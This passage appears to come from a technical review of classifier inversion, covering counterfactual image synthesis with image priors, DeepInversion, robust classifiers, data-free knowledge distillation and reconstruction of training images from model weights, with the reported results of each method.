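$$\min_x \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - x_0\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,f(x)) + \alpha R(x).$$

The level set normally has many dimensions, so an input can often satisfy the prior while staying on the level set. With finite weights, though, the prior also pulls the output away from the target. A few nearest-point steps at the end can restore the match, making only a small, invisible change to the input.

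A common image prior is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R_{\mathrm{TV}}(x) = \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{\big(\Delta^{\mathrm{h}}_{ij}\big)^2 + \big(\Delta^{\mathrm{v}}_{ij}\big)^2}.$$

Here $\Delta^{\mathrm{h}}_{ij}$ is the difference between a pixel and its neighbour to the right, and $\Delta^{\mathrm{v}}_{ij}$ is the difference between it and the neighbour below. In a flat grey area, changing 100 isolated pixels by $\delta$ adds about $341\delta$ to this sum. Changing a solid block of 10 by 10 pixels adds about $39\delta$, because the pixels inside the block still have equal values. Penalizing total variation therefore discourages scattered changes, but a smooth pattern can be just as meaningless as a rough one. The penalty also removes real texture such as hair. Applying it to $x - x_0$ instead of $x$ would spare the texture already in the reference.

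Another option is to measure similarity in the classifier's own layers. If $\Psi_l(x)$ is the list of activations at layer $l$, the distance becomes

$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_l \|\Psi_l(x) - \Psi_l(x_0)\|.$$

This term penalizes changes to the patterns that the network detects, but not changes that the network ignores. Zaher and colleagues also warn that an ordinary classifier's features are vulnerable to adversarial changes, as the classifier itself is. Reaching the target output requires the features in the last layers to change, so the term partly conflicts with matching the target.

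Thiagarajan and colleagues compared measuring distance in the layers with measuring it in pixels by turning unsmiling faces into faces that a classifier labels as smiling. With total variation as the prior, distance in the layers gave better images. With a stronger prior, the difference in quality disappeared, and neither distance was enough to produce a recognisable smile.

### Statistics stored in the model file

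DeepInversion, which Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Dreaming to Distill*, penalises synthetic images whose activations don't match the means and variances stored in the batch-normalisation layers:

$$R_{\mathrm{BN}}(x) = \sum_l \|\mu_l(x) - \hat\mu_l\|_2 + \sum_l \|\sigma_l^2(x) - \hat\sigma_l^2\|_2.$$

Here $\mu_l(x)$ and $\sigma_l^2(x)$ are the means and variances over a batch of synthetic images at layer $l$, and $\hat\mu_l$ and $\hat\sigma_l^2$ are the stored values. The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to lower the classification loss, this penalty, total variation and a penalty on large pixel values. It needs only the model file, but it optimizes toward class labels and uses no reference input.

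Yin and colleagues tested the images by using them to train a new network to imitate a ResNet-34 that had 95.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Images made with only the classification loss brought the new network to 13.6% accuracy, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Adding the smoothness terms raised this to 30.0%, and adding the stored statistics raised it to 91.4%. Adding a term that favours images on which the two networks disagree raised it to 93.3%.

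They also generated ImageNet images from a ResNet-50 and checked whether other classifiers recognised the intended class. The baseline, DeepDream, uses the smoothness terms but not the stored statistics.

| Classifier | DeepInversion images | DeepDream images |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50, used to make them | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 28.0% |
| Inception-V3 | 92.7% | 27.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 90.9% | 13.9% |
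| VGG-11 | 80.1% | 6.7% |

This is strong evidence that the statistics steer the search towards features that different networks share, and away from quirks of the ResNet-50. However, generating 215,000 images took about 2,800 hours on V100 graphics processors, or roughly 47 seconds per image. The backgrounds and colours also tended to look alike.

The stored statistics are averages over the whole training set, so they are less suited to a single reference input. A real photograph of a polar bear on snow could have quite different statistics, and would then incur a penalty before the search changes anything. Comparing each layer's activations with the reference's own, as Thiagarajan and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

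### Generating the image with an untrained network

A method can make unnatural images harder for the search to reach instead of penalising them. A deep image prior does this by writing the image as $x = G_\theta(u)$, where $G$ is an untrained convolutional network and $u$ is a fixed block of random numbers. The search then adjusts the weights $\theta$ instead of the pixels. Alkhouri and colleagues use this prior to invert classifiers to a chosen output distribution without training data.

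The effect on the search follows from the chain rule. Let $g$ be the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels, and $J_G$ the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the weights. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on the weights changes the image by about

$$\Delta x \approx -\eta\, J_G J_G^\top g.$$

A direct search on the pixels would change the image by $-\eta g$. The extra matrix filters this change. Each weight in a convolutional network influences many pixels at once, so coordinated patterns pass through more easily than isolated dots. A large enough network can still produce noise if the search runs long enough, so the prior depends partly on when the search stops.

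A coordinate network, also called an implicit neural representation, takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. Thiagarajan and colleagues first turn the position $v$ into a list of waves,

$$[a_1\cos(2\pi b_1^\top v),\; a_1\sin(2\pi b_1^\top v),\; \dots],$$

and then pass the list through layers that use a sine as their activation function. They draw 256 random frequencies $b_i$ from a normal distribution with variance 100. A typical wave then has about 12 cycles across the image, while an image 96 pixels wide can show up to 48. The starting patterns are therefore fairly coarse, although later layers can combine them into finer ones.

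### DISC

Thiagarajan and colleagues combine several of these priors in DISC, short for Deep Inversion for Synthesizing Counterfactuals. DISC starts from a reference image and a desired prediction. With $x = G_\theta(u)$ for a convolutional generator, or the equivalent for a coordinate network, it minimises

$$\lambda_1 \sum_l \|\Psi_l(x) - \Psi_l(x_0)\| + \lambda_2 L_{\mathrm{mc}}(x) + \lambda_3 H(q, f(x)).$$

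The first term keeps the image similar to the reference, and the last is the cross-entropy between the desired and actual predictions. The middle term, called manifold consistency, is meant to keep the image close to realistic data. DISC has two versions of it.

#### Predicted errors and class centres

One version uses a loss predictor, the second network that learns alongside the classifier. For a pair of training images whose true losses satisfy $s_i > s_j$, the predictor's own loss is

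$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - (\hat s_i - \hat s_j)\big),$$

where $\hat s_i$ and $\hat s_j$ are its predictions. This teaches the predictor to rank images by difficulty. During inversion, the consistency term is $|\hat s(x) - s^*|$, where $s^*$ is the median prediction on a held-out validation set, Thiagarajan and colleagues explain in the published version. The ranking loss stays the same if every prediction shifts by a constant, so the predictor's scale is arbitrary, and setting a sensible $s^*$ requires real data.

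The other version needs a classifier that learned a centre for each class in its feature space. A similarity score $k_c(x)$ falls as the image's features move away from the centre of class $c$. The consistency term is

$$\max\big(0,\; k_{\mathrm{source}}(x) - k_{\mathrm{target}}(x) + 0.5\big),$$

which reaches zero once the image is closer to the target class than to its original class by a fixed margin.

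Like the loss predictor, the class centres must already exist when DISC makes an explanation, and an ordinary downloaded classifier has neither.

Both terms also need changes for a mixed target such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The margin is defined for a single target class. The loss-predictor term would pull the image towards a more confident prediction, because any image that gets at most 0.5 for every class has a true loss of at least 0.69, and an accurate classifier's median loss is usually far lower. One fix for the loss-predictor term would be to set $s^*$ from validation images whose outputs resemble the target, if there are enough of them.

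#### Gradual optimisation

Lowering the similarity weight $\lambda_1$ allows larger changes, but lowering it all at once often gives unrealistic images. DISC instead works in stages. It first adjusts only one layer of the generator and leaves the others at their initial values. Each later stage allows one more layer to change and lowers $\lambda_1$ by a fixed factor.

#### Results

Thiagarajan and colleagues tested DISC on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of faces, and on 10,015 images of skin lesions from the ISIC 2018 challenge. The classifiers were ResNet-18 networks that took 96-by-96-pixel images. The main tests turned 5,000 unsmiling faces into smiling ones and 800 melanomas into moles (nevi).

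The evaluation uses three measures. Pixel error is the size of the change. Spread is the area of a box around the clearly changed pixels, as a fraction of the image, so a low value means a local change. Classifier discrepancy tests whether the changes contain real features of the target class. It compares the original classifier with a new one trained on real unsmiling faces and synthetic smiling ones. The discrepancy is the original classifier's accuracy minus the new classifier's accuracy on real test images. If the synthetic smiles contain only meaningless patterns, the new classifier should do badly on real smiles.

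All the versions below measure similarity in the network's layers. Each cell gives the result for faces, then for skin lesions.

| Image prior | Consistency term | Pixel error | Spread | Classifier discrepancy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total variation | None | 0.36 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 0.31 / 0.32 |
| Convolutional network | None | 0.09 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.28 |
| Coordinate network | None | 0.11 / 0.19 | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.26 / 0.25 |
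| Convolutional network | Loss predictor | 0.19 / 0.23 | 0.26 / 0.25 | 0.15 / 0.17 |
| Coordinate network | Loss predictor | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.18 / 0.22 | 0.08 / 0.11 |

The untrained generators made the changes smaller and more local than total variation did, but often too faint to interpret. Adding the loss predictor to the coordinate network doubled the pixel error on faces and cut the classifier discrepancy from 0.26 to 0.08. The changes were now around the mouth and cheeks. The class centres made little difference, apparently because they detect only images very unlike the training data.

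In another example, the reference had missing pixels. Without a consistency term, the generator copied the gap, but with the loss predictor it filled the gap in. That makes the image more realistic, though it also changes something unrelated to the requested prediction. (Priors can distort an explanation in this way.)

The low classifier discrepancy is encouraging but doesn't prove that people can see the relevant change. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, discuss "non-robust" features, patterns that people can't see but that still predict the class of new images. A classifier trained on synthetic smiles could learn such patterns and still do well on real photographs. The local changes and the sample images make this less likely for DISC. None of the three metrics measures how close the output came to the desired prediction,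 so the experiments don't show whether DISC can reach a precise distribution.

### Classifiers that resist small changes

The invisible change in the earlier example works because the classifier is sensitive to many tiny adjustments at once. Adversarial training reduces this sensitivity by minimising the loss on the worst small change to each training image:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_w(x + \delta), y\big)\Big].$$

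Here $w$ stands for the classifier's weights and $L$ for its loss. Suppose that after such training, changing every pixel by up to 8 levels can shift the log-odds by at most 1. If the model is roughly linear, the shift of 5.9 now requires changing at least some pixels by 47 levels, which people can see. Experiments suggest that the change often means something to them, though this isn't guaranteed.

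*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) used one adversarially trained classifier for a wide range of image-synthesis tasks, without a separate generative model. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) explains that raising a class's probability under a robust classifier adds recognisable features of that class, whereas doing so under an ordinary classifier makes imperceptible, meaningless changes.

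Part of the reason is that ordinary training puts few limits on gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the input to every logit changes each logit's gradient but not the probabilities. That alteration is harmless here because it cancels in the log-odds. But the ordinary loss also depends only on the outputs at the training images, so it does little to constrain how steeply the log-odds change around them. Adversarial training does constrain the gradients, because it uses them to find worst-case changes to the images.

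In *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin (2022) measured the quality of counterfactual images on CIFAR-10 by their Fréchet inception distance (FID) from the training images. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. Counterfactuals from a robust softmax classifier had an FID of 43.65, while those from a robust classifier built from a separate model of each class had an FID of 37.92. The second classifier was less accurate on unaltered images, at 88.1% against 90.8%. Using ten search steps instead of seven pushed the prediction further but made the images less like real ones, raising the FIDs to 50.85 and 42.33.

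More recently, Torp and colleagues did the reverse, training a face-recognition network, a ResNet-152, to rely on non-robust features. This reduced the success rate of an attack that tries to reconstruct recognisable faces from 84% to 6.5%, with another network judging each identity. Among existing defences against such attacks, the loss of robustness predicted almost all of the gain in privacy. The attacks use outside image data and are designed to recover identities, so they don't meet the conditions here. But because the experiment changed the features that the network learned, it is better evidence of a cause than a comparison of unrelated models.

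Robust training lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't by itself make a classifier a good image generator, as Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Your Classifier Can Do More*. *MAGIC* (2022) compromises by training against smaller changes to keep accuracy high. More importantly, robust training needs data and produces a different classifier, so a clear picture from the robust replacement may mislead someone who wants to understand a classifier already in use.

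### Using another model to measure or generate

Zaher and colleagues avoid this problem by using a robust network only to measure distance, while the classifier under study stays the same. If $h_k$ gives the activations at the robust network's layer $k$, and $N_k$ is their number, a small change $v$ to the image has a squared length of

$$\sum_k \frac{1}{N_k}\|J_{h_k}(x)\,v\|^2.$$

This measure alone doesn't exclude scattered changes that barely affect the robust features, because such changes are short by it. The method therefore restricts the search to images that StyleGAN, a trained image generator, can produce. It starts with a path from the reference to a real image of the target class and shortens it under the robust measure. It then moves the endpoint towards the reference while keeping the target label. The method outperformed earlier searches within generators in tests on three image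 datasets. However, it needs a trained generator and an example of the target class.

Most other recent counterfactual methods for images also depend on data. *LeapFactual* (2025) divides the field into methods that place a generative model in front of the classifier and methods that train a generative model on the classifier's outputs. *CounterFlow* (2026) trains a flow model on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to transform images gradually. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) can explain an ordinary classifier without a robust helper, but it uses a trained diffusion model. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) needs no extra training, but it takes features from correctly classified example images.

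The recent method closest to working without training data may be a sparse image-space search, which *FiRe* (2026) describes among earlier methods. It directly optimises a change to a small part of the image, without following a generative model's steps. Its target is still a different class rather than a chosen distribution. No method from 2025 or 2026 seems to produce natural-looking counterfactuals from an ordinary classifier's weights alone.

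### Vision transformers

Vision transformers lack batch-normalisation statistics, so a search on one has weaker priors unless it borrows statistics from real data, as PMI does. Three other methods use the way these models divide an image into patches. They generate images from noise, rather than from a reference image, to help compress or copy a model.

*Sparse Model Inversion* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) discards image patches that seem to be background. A transformer collects information for its prediction in a special class token, and the attention weights show how much this token draws on each patch. After 50, 100, 200 and 300 of its 4,000 steps, the method removes the 30% of remaining patches with the lowest weights, leaving about 47 of 196. In dense inversion, which updates every patch, the background patches lowered the classification loss only from 10.78 to 10.69, while the foreground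 patches lowered it to 0.12.

*Patch Rebirth* (Heo and Choi, 2025) argues that low-attention patches are useful too. Images that kept only high-attention, low-attention or randomly chosen patches were about equally good for training, with accuracies between 92.5% and 92.8%. Given enough steps, the patches that had looked uninformative developed features of the class. The method sets aside the most important quarter of the patches as one sparse image, continues with the rest, and repeats until it has four images from a single run.

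Choi, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Paint*, found that discarding scattered patches breaks objects apart. Their method draws the important parts of the image towards a chosen point $(a_x, a_y)$ by penalising

$$\sum_{i,j} S(i,j)\,\frac{(a_x - i)^2 + (a_y - j)^2}{W^2 + H^2},$$

where $S(i,j)$ is the share of the target logit's sensitivity at that pixel, and $W$ and $H$ are the image's width and height. It then removes the patches farthest from the point. At regular intervals, it also passes the image through a filter that weakens fine detail, because DeepInversion images had about 6.3 times as large a share of high-frequency content as real photographs.

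The table compares each method with dense inversion of DeiT-Base, a vision transformer. The accuracy is for a version of the model compressed to 4-bit weights using the synthetic images.

| Method | Patches | Speed against dense | Accuracy with dense images | Accuracy with the method's images |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hu and colleagues | Keeps high-attention patches | 3.79× | 75.99% | 77.51% |
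| Heo and Choi | Keeps all, spread over four images | 5.82× | 80.19% | 80.15% |
| Choi and colleagues | Keeps patches near a chosen point | 5.09× | 75.11% | 77.35% |

The set-ups differ, so the accuracies are comparable only within a row. With seven images per run instead of four, Heo and Choi reached a speed-up of about 10.7 times and an accuracy of 80.01%. In a test of copying a model on CIFAR-10, Choi and colleagues report a gain of up to 5.33 percentage points over dense inversion, but a gain of only 0.25 points over the method of Hu and colleagues. Paint did worse than DeepInversion at compressing convolutional networks, which do have batch-normalisation statistics. For a ResNet-18 with 3-bit numbers, the accuracy was 59.3% with Paint and 65.3% with DeepInversion.

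These results measure how useful the images are for training or calibration, and an image can be useful without looking natural. Hu and colleagues, like Heo and Choi, aim for plain class labels. Paint softens the label by giving the intended class a probability $\tau$, tested between 0.70 and 0.95, and dividing the rest equally among the other classes. This is a full, though very restricted, target distribution, meant to make the model's confidence on synthetic images more like its confidence on real ones.

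These methods would need a change to work with a reference image, because a transformer's output for 47 patches can differ from its output for all 196. If a search discarded the background and later restored it from the reference, the restored image's output could miss the target. Keeping the background patches in the calculation but fixing them at their reference values would avoid this, but it would lose much of the speed-up.

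## How are many matching inputs produced at once, and do they resemble the training data?

The searches described so far return one input at a time, but some uses need thousands. For example, someone who has a large classifier but not its training data may want to train a smaller copy on synthetic images. One approach draws many target distributions and runs a separate search for each. Another trains a generator once against the frozen classifier, and each new input then takes a single forward pass. The published versions of both approaches drop the reference input.

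### Drawing many targets

*Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* takes the first approach, starting its searches from noise. It chooses targets in an unusual way, using the classifier's weights to estimate which classes are alike. This avoids many of the targets that make little sense, such as an equal split of probability between "dog" and "plane", which would often come up if targets were drawn uniformly at random.

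In the last layer, each class $i$ has a list of weights $w_i$, and an image's logit for that class is high when its features point in the same direction as $w_i$. The method measures the similarity of two classes by the cosine of the angle between their weights:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{w_i^\top w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|}.$$

For each class, the method rescales that class's row of $C$ to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the row by a factor $\beta$. The results are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of positive numbers that sum to one. The average draw equals the parameters divided by their total, and a larger total keeps the draws closer to that average.

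Suppose a classifier has the classes cat, dog and truck, and the cosines between the cat weights and the weights for each class are 1, 0.4 and −0.2. Rescaling gives (1, 0.5, 0). A Dirichlet distribution needs positive parameters, so the zero must be replaced with a small positive number. With 0.05, the average target for "cat" is about (0.65, 0.32, 0.03), and one possible draw is (0.7, 0.25, 0.05).

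The factor $\beta$ controls how mixed the targets are. In this example, the cat probability has a standard deviation of 0.30 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.45 when $\beta = 0.1$. The largest standard deviation possible with the same average cat probability is 0.48, which would require every target to put all its probability on one class, so most targets at $\beta = 0.1$ are close to plain labels. The published tests made half the images with each setting. At both settings, dog is the most probable class in about three in ten of the targets drawn for "cat". This mismatch does no harm if the smaller copy learns from the classifier's actual output for each image.

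The tests used a softmax temperature of 20, dividing every logit by 20 before applying softmax. To produce (0.7, 0.25, 0.05) at this temperature, the cat logit must exceed the dog logit by $20 \ln(0.7/0.25)$, or about 20.6. Ordinary softmax, with a temperature of 1, would then give "dog" a probability of about one in a billion. An image that matches a mixed target perfectly at temperature 20 can therefore be classified as a cat with near certainty at temperature 1. Setting the temperature to 1 in the method would make it meet the target condition as defined here.

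### What a student learns from a full distribution

Copying a classifier in this way is called knowledge distillation. A small network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. A full distribution gives the student more to learn from than a single label does.

Suppose the student's output for an image is (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) over cat, dog and truck. If the student is trained only on the label "cat", the error at its logits is (−0.3, 0.15, 0.15), so training lowers the dog and truck logits equally. If it is trained instead on the teacher's output of (0.7, 0.25, 0.05), the error is (0, −0.1, 0.1), so training leaves the cat logit unchanged, raises the dog logit and lowers the truck logit. The student learns that this cat looks more like a dog than a truck, information that the label doesn't contain.

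The first results with Data Impressions were good only on simple images. A student trained on 24,000 synthetic digits reached 98.77% accuracy on MNIST, against 98.92% for the same network trained on the real digits. The corresponding figures were 79.62% and 89.43% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and 69.56% and 80.04% on CIFAR-10. Most of the CIFAR-10 images looked nothing like real photographs, although a few made from near-certain targets contained a recognisable bird, cat, car or deer.

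### Data-free distillation in 2025 and 2026

Later methods mostly replaced the separate searches with a generator, and many borrowed DeepInversion's penalty on batch-normalisation statistics. In *Coupling the Generator with Teacher for Effective Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built the generator as an approximate inverse of the teacher. They split the teacher into blocks, trained a small generator to reverse each one, and got the best results with four blocks.

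They also computed target features for the last layer by softening each label slightly, so that its log-odds were finite, and applying the layer's pseudoinverse to the resulting logits. A loss term uses these features to make the synthetic images more varied. In one CIFAR-10 test, the whole procedure took 1.39 GPU hours, against 11.67 for DeepInversion, and gave a more accurate student.

*Close Shortcut Wins Long* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scaled up to the full ImageNet dataset with a generator trained to use a wider range of image frequencies. *Beyond Statistical Priors* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the stored statistics with other information for teachers without batch normalisation. The table compares each student's accuracy after training on synthetic images with that of the same network trained on real images. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

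| Method | Dataset | Teacher and student | Real images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 95.20% | 95.26% |
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 77.10% | 77.68% |
| Lyu and colleagues | ImageNet | ResNet-50, ResNet-50 | 75.45% | 69.34% |
| He and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | ConvNeXt-T, ConvNeXt-N | 86.27% | 83.40% |
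| He and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | ViT-S, ViT-T | 83.20% | 71.16% |

On small images, the students trained on synthetic data did as well as those trained on real data. The students trained on synthetic data learned from the teacher's full outputs, while the others learned only from labels, so this result doesn't show that the synthetic images are better than photographs. The results in the last two rows are a bigger advance, because ConvNeXt and ViT don't use batch normalisation and none of the earlier methods in the comparison exceeded 40% on either pair.

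He and colleagues achieved this partly by asking a language model for 200 descriptions of each class and converting them into numbers with a text encoder trained on images and captions. The method is "data-free" only in a loose sense, because it uses no photographs directly but the language model and text encoder were both trained on huge amounts of outside data. The descriptions weren't essential in a CIFAR-10 test, where accuracy was 93.91% with them and 92.69% without. Most of the gain in that test came from two other terms, one based on the assumption that objects usually appear near the centre of a photograph and one that makes the student rely on the same parts of an image as the teacher.

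They also looked at why the stored statistics had worked so well in older networks. Matching the statistics of only the deepest block produced students nearly as accurate as those produced by matching every block, while matching shallow blocks barely helped. The useful information therefore seems to concern the content of the images more than their texture.

At the other extreme, *ZOPGA-KD* (2026) uses no generator and needs only the teacher's logits, not its weights or architecture. That would allow distillation from a model that someone can query but not download, provided the service returns logits.

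A student's accuracy is poor evidence that the synthetic images look real. On CIFAR-10, the images that Lyu and colleagues generated from a VGG-11 teacher were very far from the real photographs, with an FID of 288, compared with about 44 for the counterfactuals from Yin's robust softmax classifier. Yet the student reached 92.70% accuracy, slightly above its teacher's 92.25%. *Post-Pruning Accuracy Recovery via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) likewise concludes that distillation doesn't strictly need photorealistic images. Its "dream-like" textures were enough to restore a network's accuracy after some of its weights were removed.

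### Training one generator for many targets

In *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) give their generator a whole distribution as its target, whereas most of these generators aim for class labels. They draw one random number per class from a normal distribution and apply softmax to get the target $q$. The generator builds an image from $q$ and random noise. Partway through, it also receives a grid of zeros with ones in the row and column of the most probable class. The frozen classifier then processes the image, and the error passes back through it to update the generator's weights.

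*Network Inversion and Its Applications* gives the full loss, which has four terms:

$$L = \lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \lambda_2\,H(y, p) + \lambda_3 L_{\cos} + \lambda_4 L_{\mathrm{orth}}.$$

Here $p$ is the classifier's output and $y$ is the label with the highest probability in $q$, written as a one followed or preceded by zeros. The first term rewards matching the whole target, and the second rewards certainty about the label. These goals conflict. Leaving out the last two terms, the output that minimises the loss is

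$$p = \frac{\lambda_1 q + \lambda_2 y}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}.$$

With equal weights and the target (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), even a perfect generator would produce (0.75, 0.15, 0.10). Matching the target would require setting $\lambda_2$ to zero.

The other two terms keep the generator from making nearly the same image every time, which tends to happen with cross-entropy alone. They compare the features $h_i$ of the $N$ images in a batch, taken from near the end of the classifier:

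$$L_{\cos} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\cos(h_i, h_j), \qquad L_{\mathrm{orth}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}(G_{ij} - \delta_{ij})^2.$$

$G_{ij}$ is the inner product of $h_i$ and $h_j$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The cosine term falls as the features point in more varied directions, but positive and negative values can cancel. Suppose two images are near-copies with a cosine of 0.9, and each has a cosine of −0.45 with a third image. The three cosines average to zero, so the cosine term doesn't penalize the near-copies. The second penalty does, because it squares each entry.

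If two images have the same output distribution, their last-layer features can differ only in directions that leave the log-odds unchanged. For such images, the penalties therefore encourage only feature differences that don't affect the output. A generator still covers only part of a level set. With 100 noise inputs, it can cover at most 100 of the level set's 775 dimensions for a typical ten-class digit classifier.

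The tests used small convolutional classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In an analysis of the generated images' features, the classifier's label matched the most probable class in the target more than 95% of the time. At one setting of the penalties, the images of each class formed two separate clusters, and a heavier cosine penalty produced more clusters. The images therefore vary within a class, but they hardly cover all the matching inputs.

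The accuracy figure measures only whether the labels match. The paper describes the images as "unlike anything the model was trained on" and says they are confidently classified. But with ten classes and standard normal draws, the largest probability in a target is typically around 0.3, so the classifier's outputs for these images probably didn't match the sampled distributions closely.

Adding a reference input to either approach would be fairly easy. Separate searches could all start from the same photograph and penalize distance from it, which would produce a series of versions with different output distributions. A generator could take the photograph as an extra input, with the same penalty in its loss. There are no published results for either modification.

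### Making the outputs resemble training examples

An image can resemble the training data by looking like a typical member of its class or by reproducing a particular training example. How much this difference matters for privacy depends on the classes. In a face-recognition model with one class per person, a typical image of a class reveals that person's face, but a typical 3 from a digit classifier reveals almost nothing about who wrote the training digits. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of reconstruction attacks, some researchers object that model inversion isn't an ideal way to reconstruct data because it can recover only one representative sample per class.

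*TLDR* (Training-Like Data Reconstruction; Suhail, Gupta and Sethi, 2026) adapts network inversion to try to recover particular training images from the final weights alone, without other datasets, pretrained models or a record of the training process. An earlier version, *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction* (Suhail and Sethi, 2024), describes a method that relies on the three properties of training images mentioned earlier: confident classification, resistance to small disturbances, and small gradients with respect to the weights. The method also favours smooth images with valid pixel values.

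To encourage confidence, it replaces the mixed targets with plain labels, which drops the target condition. The divergence and cross-entropy terms are then identical, because a plain label has zero entropy. The assumption about gradients also adds less than it seems to, because backpropagation starts from the error $p - y$. If the classifier gives the label a probability of 0.999, the gradients will usually be small whatever the image looks like. The resistance to disturbances and the smoothness term probably do the most to make the images realistic.

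Suhail and Sethi tested classifiers trained on 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and on 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 images from SVHN and CIFAR-10. For SVHN they used only pictures with a single digit. The reconstructions got worse as the training set grew. The CIFAR-10 reconstructions showed the general form of the objects, but some were imperfect.

#### How similar are they?

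Suhail and colleagues measure resemblance with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x, y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + k_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + k_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + k_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + k_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is an image's mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ is its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two images. The small constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ prevent division by zero. The index is 1 for identical images, and programs usually compute it in small windows and average the results.

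*Privacy Preserving Properties of Vision Classifiers* reports scores for the same reconstruction method on three kinds of small classifier: a five-layer fully connected network, a convolutional network with three convolutional layers, and a vision transformer with three attention layers. It computes each score by comparing reconstructions with their closest matches in the training set.

| Dataset | Fully connected | Convolutional | Vision transformer |
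|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| SVHN | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The fully connected network has the highest score on every dataset. This fits the paper's explanation that it has separate weights for each pixel, whereas a convolutional network reuses its weights across the image. The other two networks have similar scores, and their order reverses on SVHN.

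The scores are weak evidence that the classifiers memorised particular images. Almost any well-formed 3 will closely match one of the thousands of training digits, and the large black backgrounds in MNIST images raise their similarity further. Suhail and Sethi don't give the same scores for real images that the classifier never saw. If new digits from the test set also averaged 0.83 against their closest training images, the scores would be evidence only that the generator had learned to draw digits. The decline in quality with larger training sets is better evidence of memorisation, since a larger set offers more chances of a close match, but the paper supports it only with sample images.

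### Using the traces that training leaves in the weights

TLDR looks for images on which the classifier behaves as it does on training data, while *Generator Born from Classifier* (Yu and Wang, 2023) looks for images that would explain the classifier's final weights.

Their method relies on a theorem about gradient descent. Under certain conditions, if training continues after a network classifies every example correctly, the weights approach a maximum-margin solution, up to rescaling. This is roughly the smallest set of weights for which the correct logit exceeds every other logit by at least 1 on each training example. At such a solution, the weights $w$ satisfy

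$$\Lambda w = \sum_i \sum_{c \ne y_i} \mu_{ic}\big(\nabla_w z_{y_i}(x_i) - \nabla_w z_c(x_i)\big), \qquad \mu_{ic} \ge 0.$$

The sum runs over the training examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix that accounts for how the logits scale with each weight. The multiplier $\mu_{ic}$ can be positive only if example $i$ has the smallest margin in the training set and $c$ is its second most probable class. The weights are therefore a combination of gradients from only the examples nearest the decision boundary.

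For a linear two-class model without a bias, the gradients are the examples. Suppose the training set has one example per class, at (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The smallest difference between the two weight rows that gives both examples a margin of 1 is (1, 0), which equals half the first example minus half the second. But the examples (1, 5) and (−1, 5) give the same weights, so the equation alone can't always identify the training data.

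Deep networks have many more weights, and each weight provides one equation. A set of 500 MNIST digits has 392,000 unknown pixel values, the same as the number of weights in a single fully connected layer from 784 pixels to 500 units. The full CIFAR-10 training set has about 154 million unknown values, but a ResNet-34 has only about 21 million weights. This may be why small training sets are easier to reconstruct, though the count is rough because only the examples with the smallest margin enter the sum and many equations may overlap.

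Yu and Wang train a generator to produce images that satisfy the equation. At each step, they compute the right-hand side from a batch of generated images, using multipliers from a second network, and penalise its difference from the actual weights. Another penalty keeps the gap between the two highest logits within a narrow range. The method uses no training images, but it needs the approximate class frequencies and uses the size of the training set to scale the equation. It has no reference input and sets only one gap between logits instead of a full distribution.

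The paper tests the method on fully connected three-layer classifiers, trained on either 500 MNIST digits or 100 faces from CelebA, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The generators produced recognisable digits and faces, which the paper shows next to their closest training images by SSIM. In another test, a single generator trained using two classifiers, one for the digits 0 to 4 and the other for 5 to 9, produced all ten digits. These results are impressive for a method that uses no images, but the classifiers were trained on very little data until the loss converged, conditions in which the theorem should work best.

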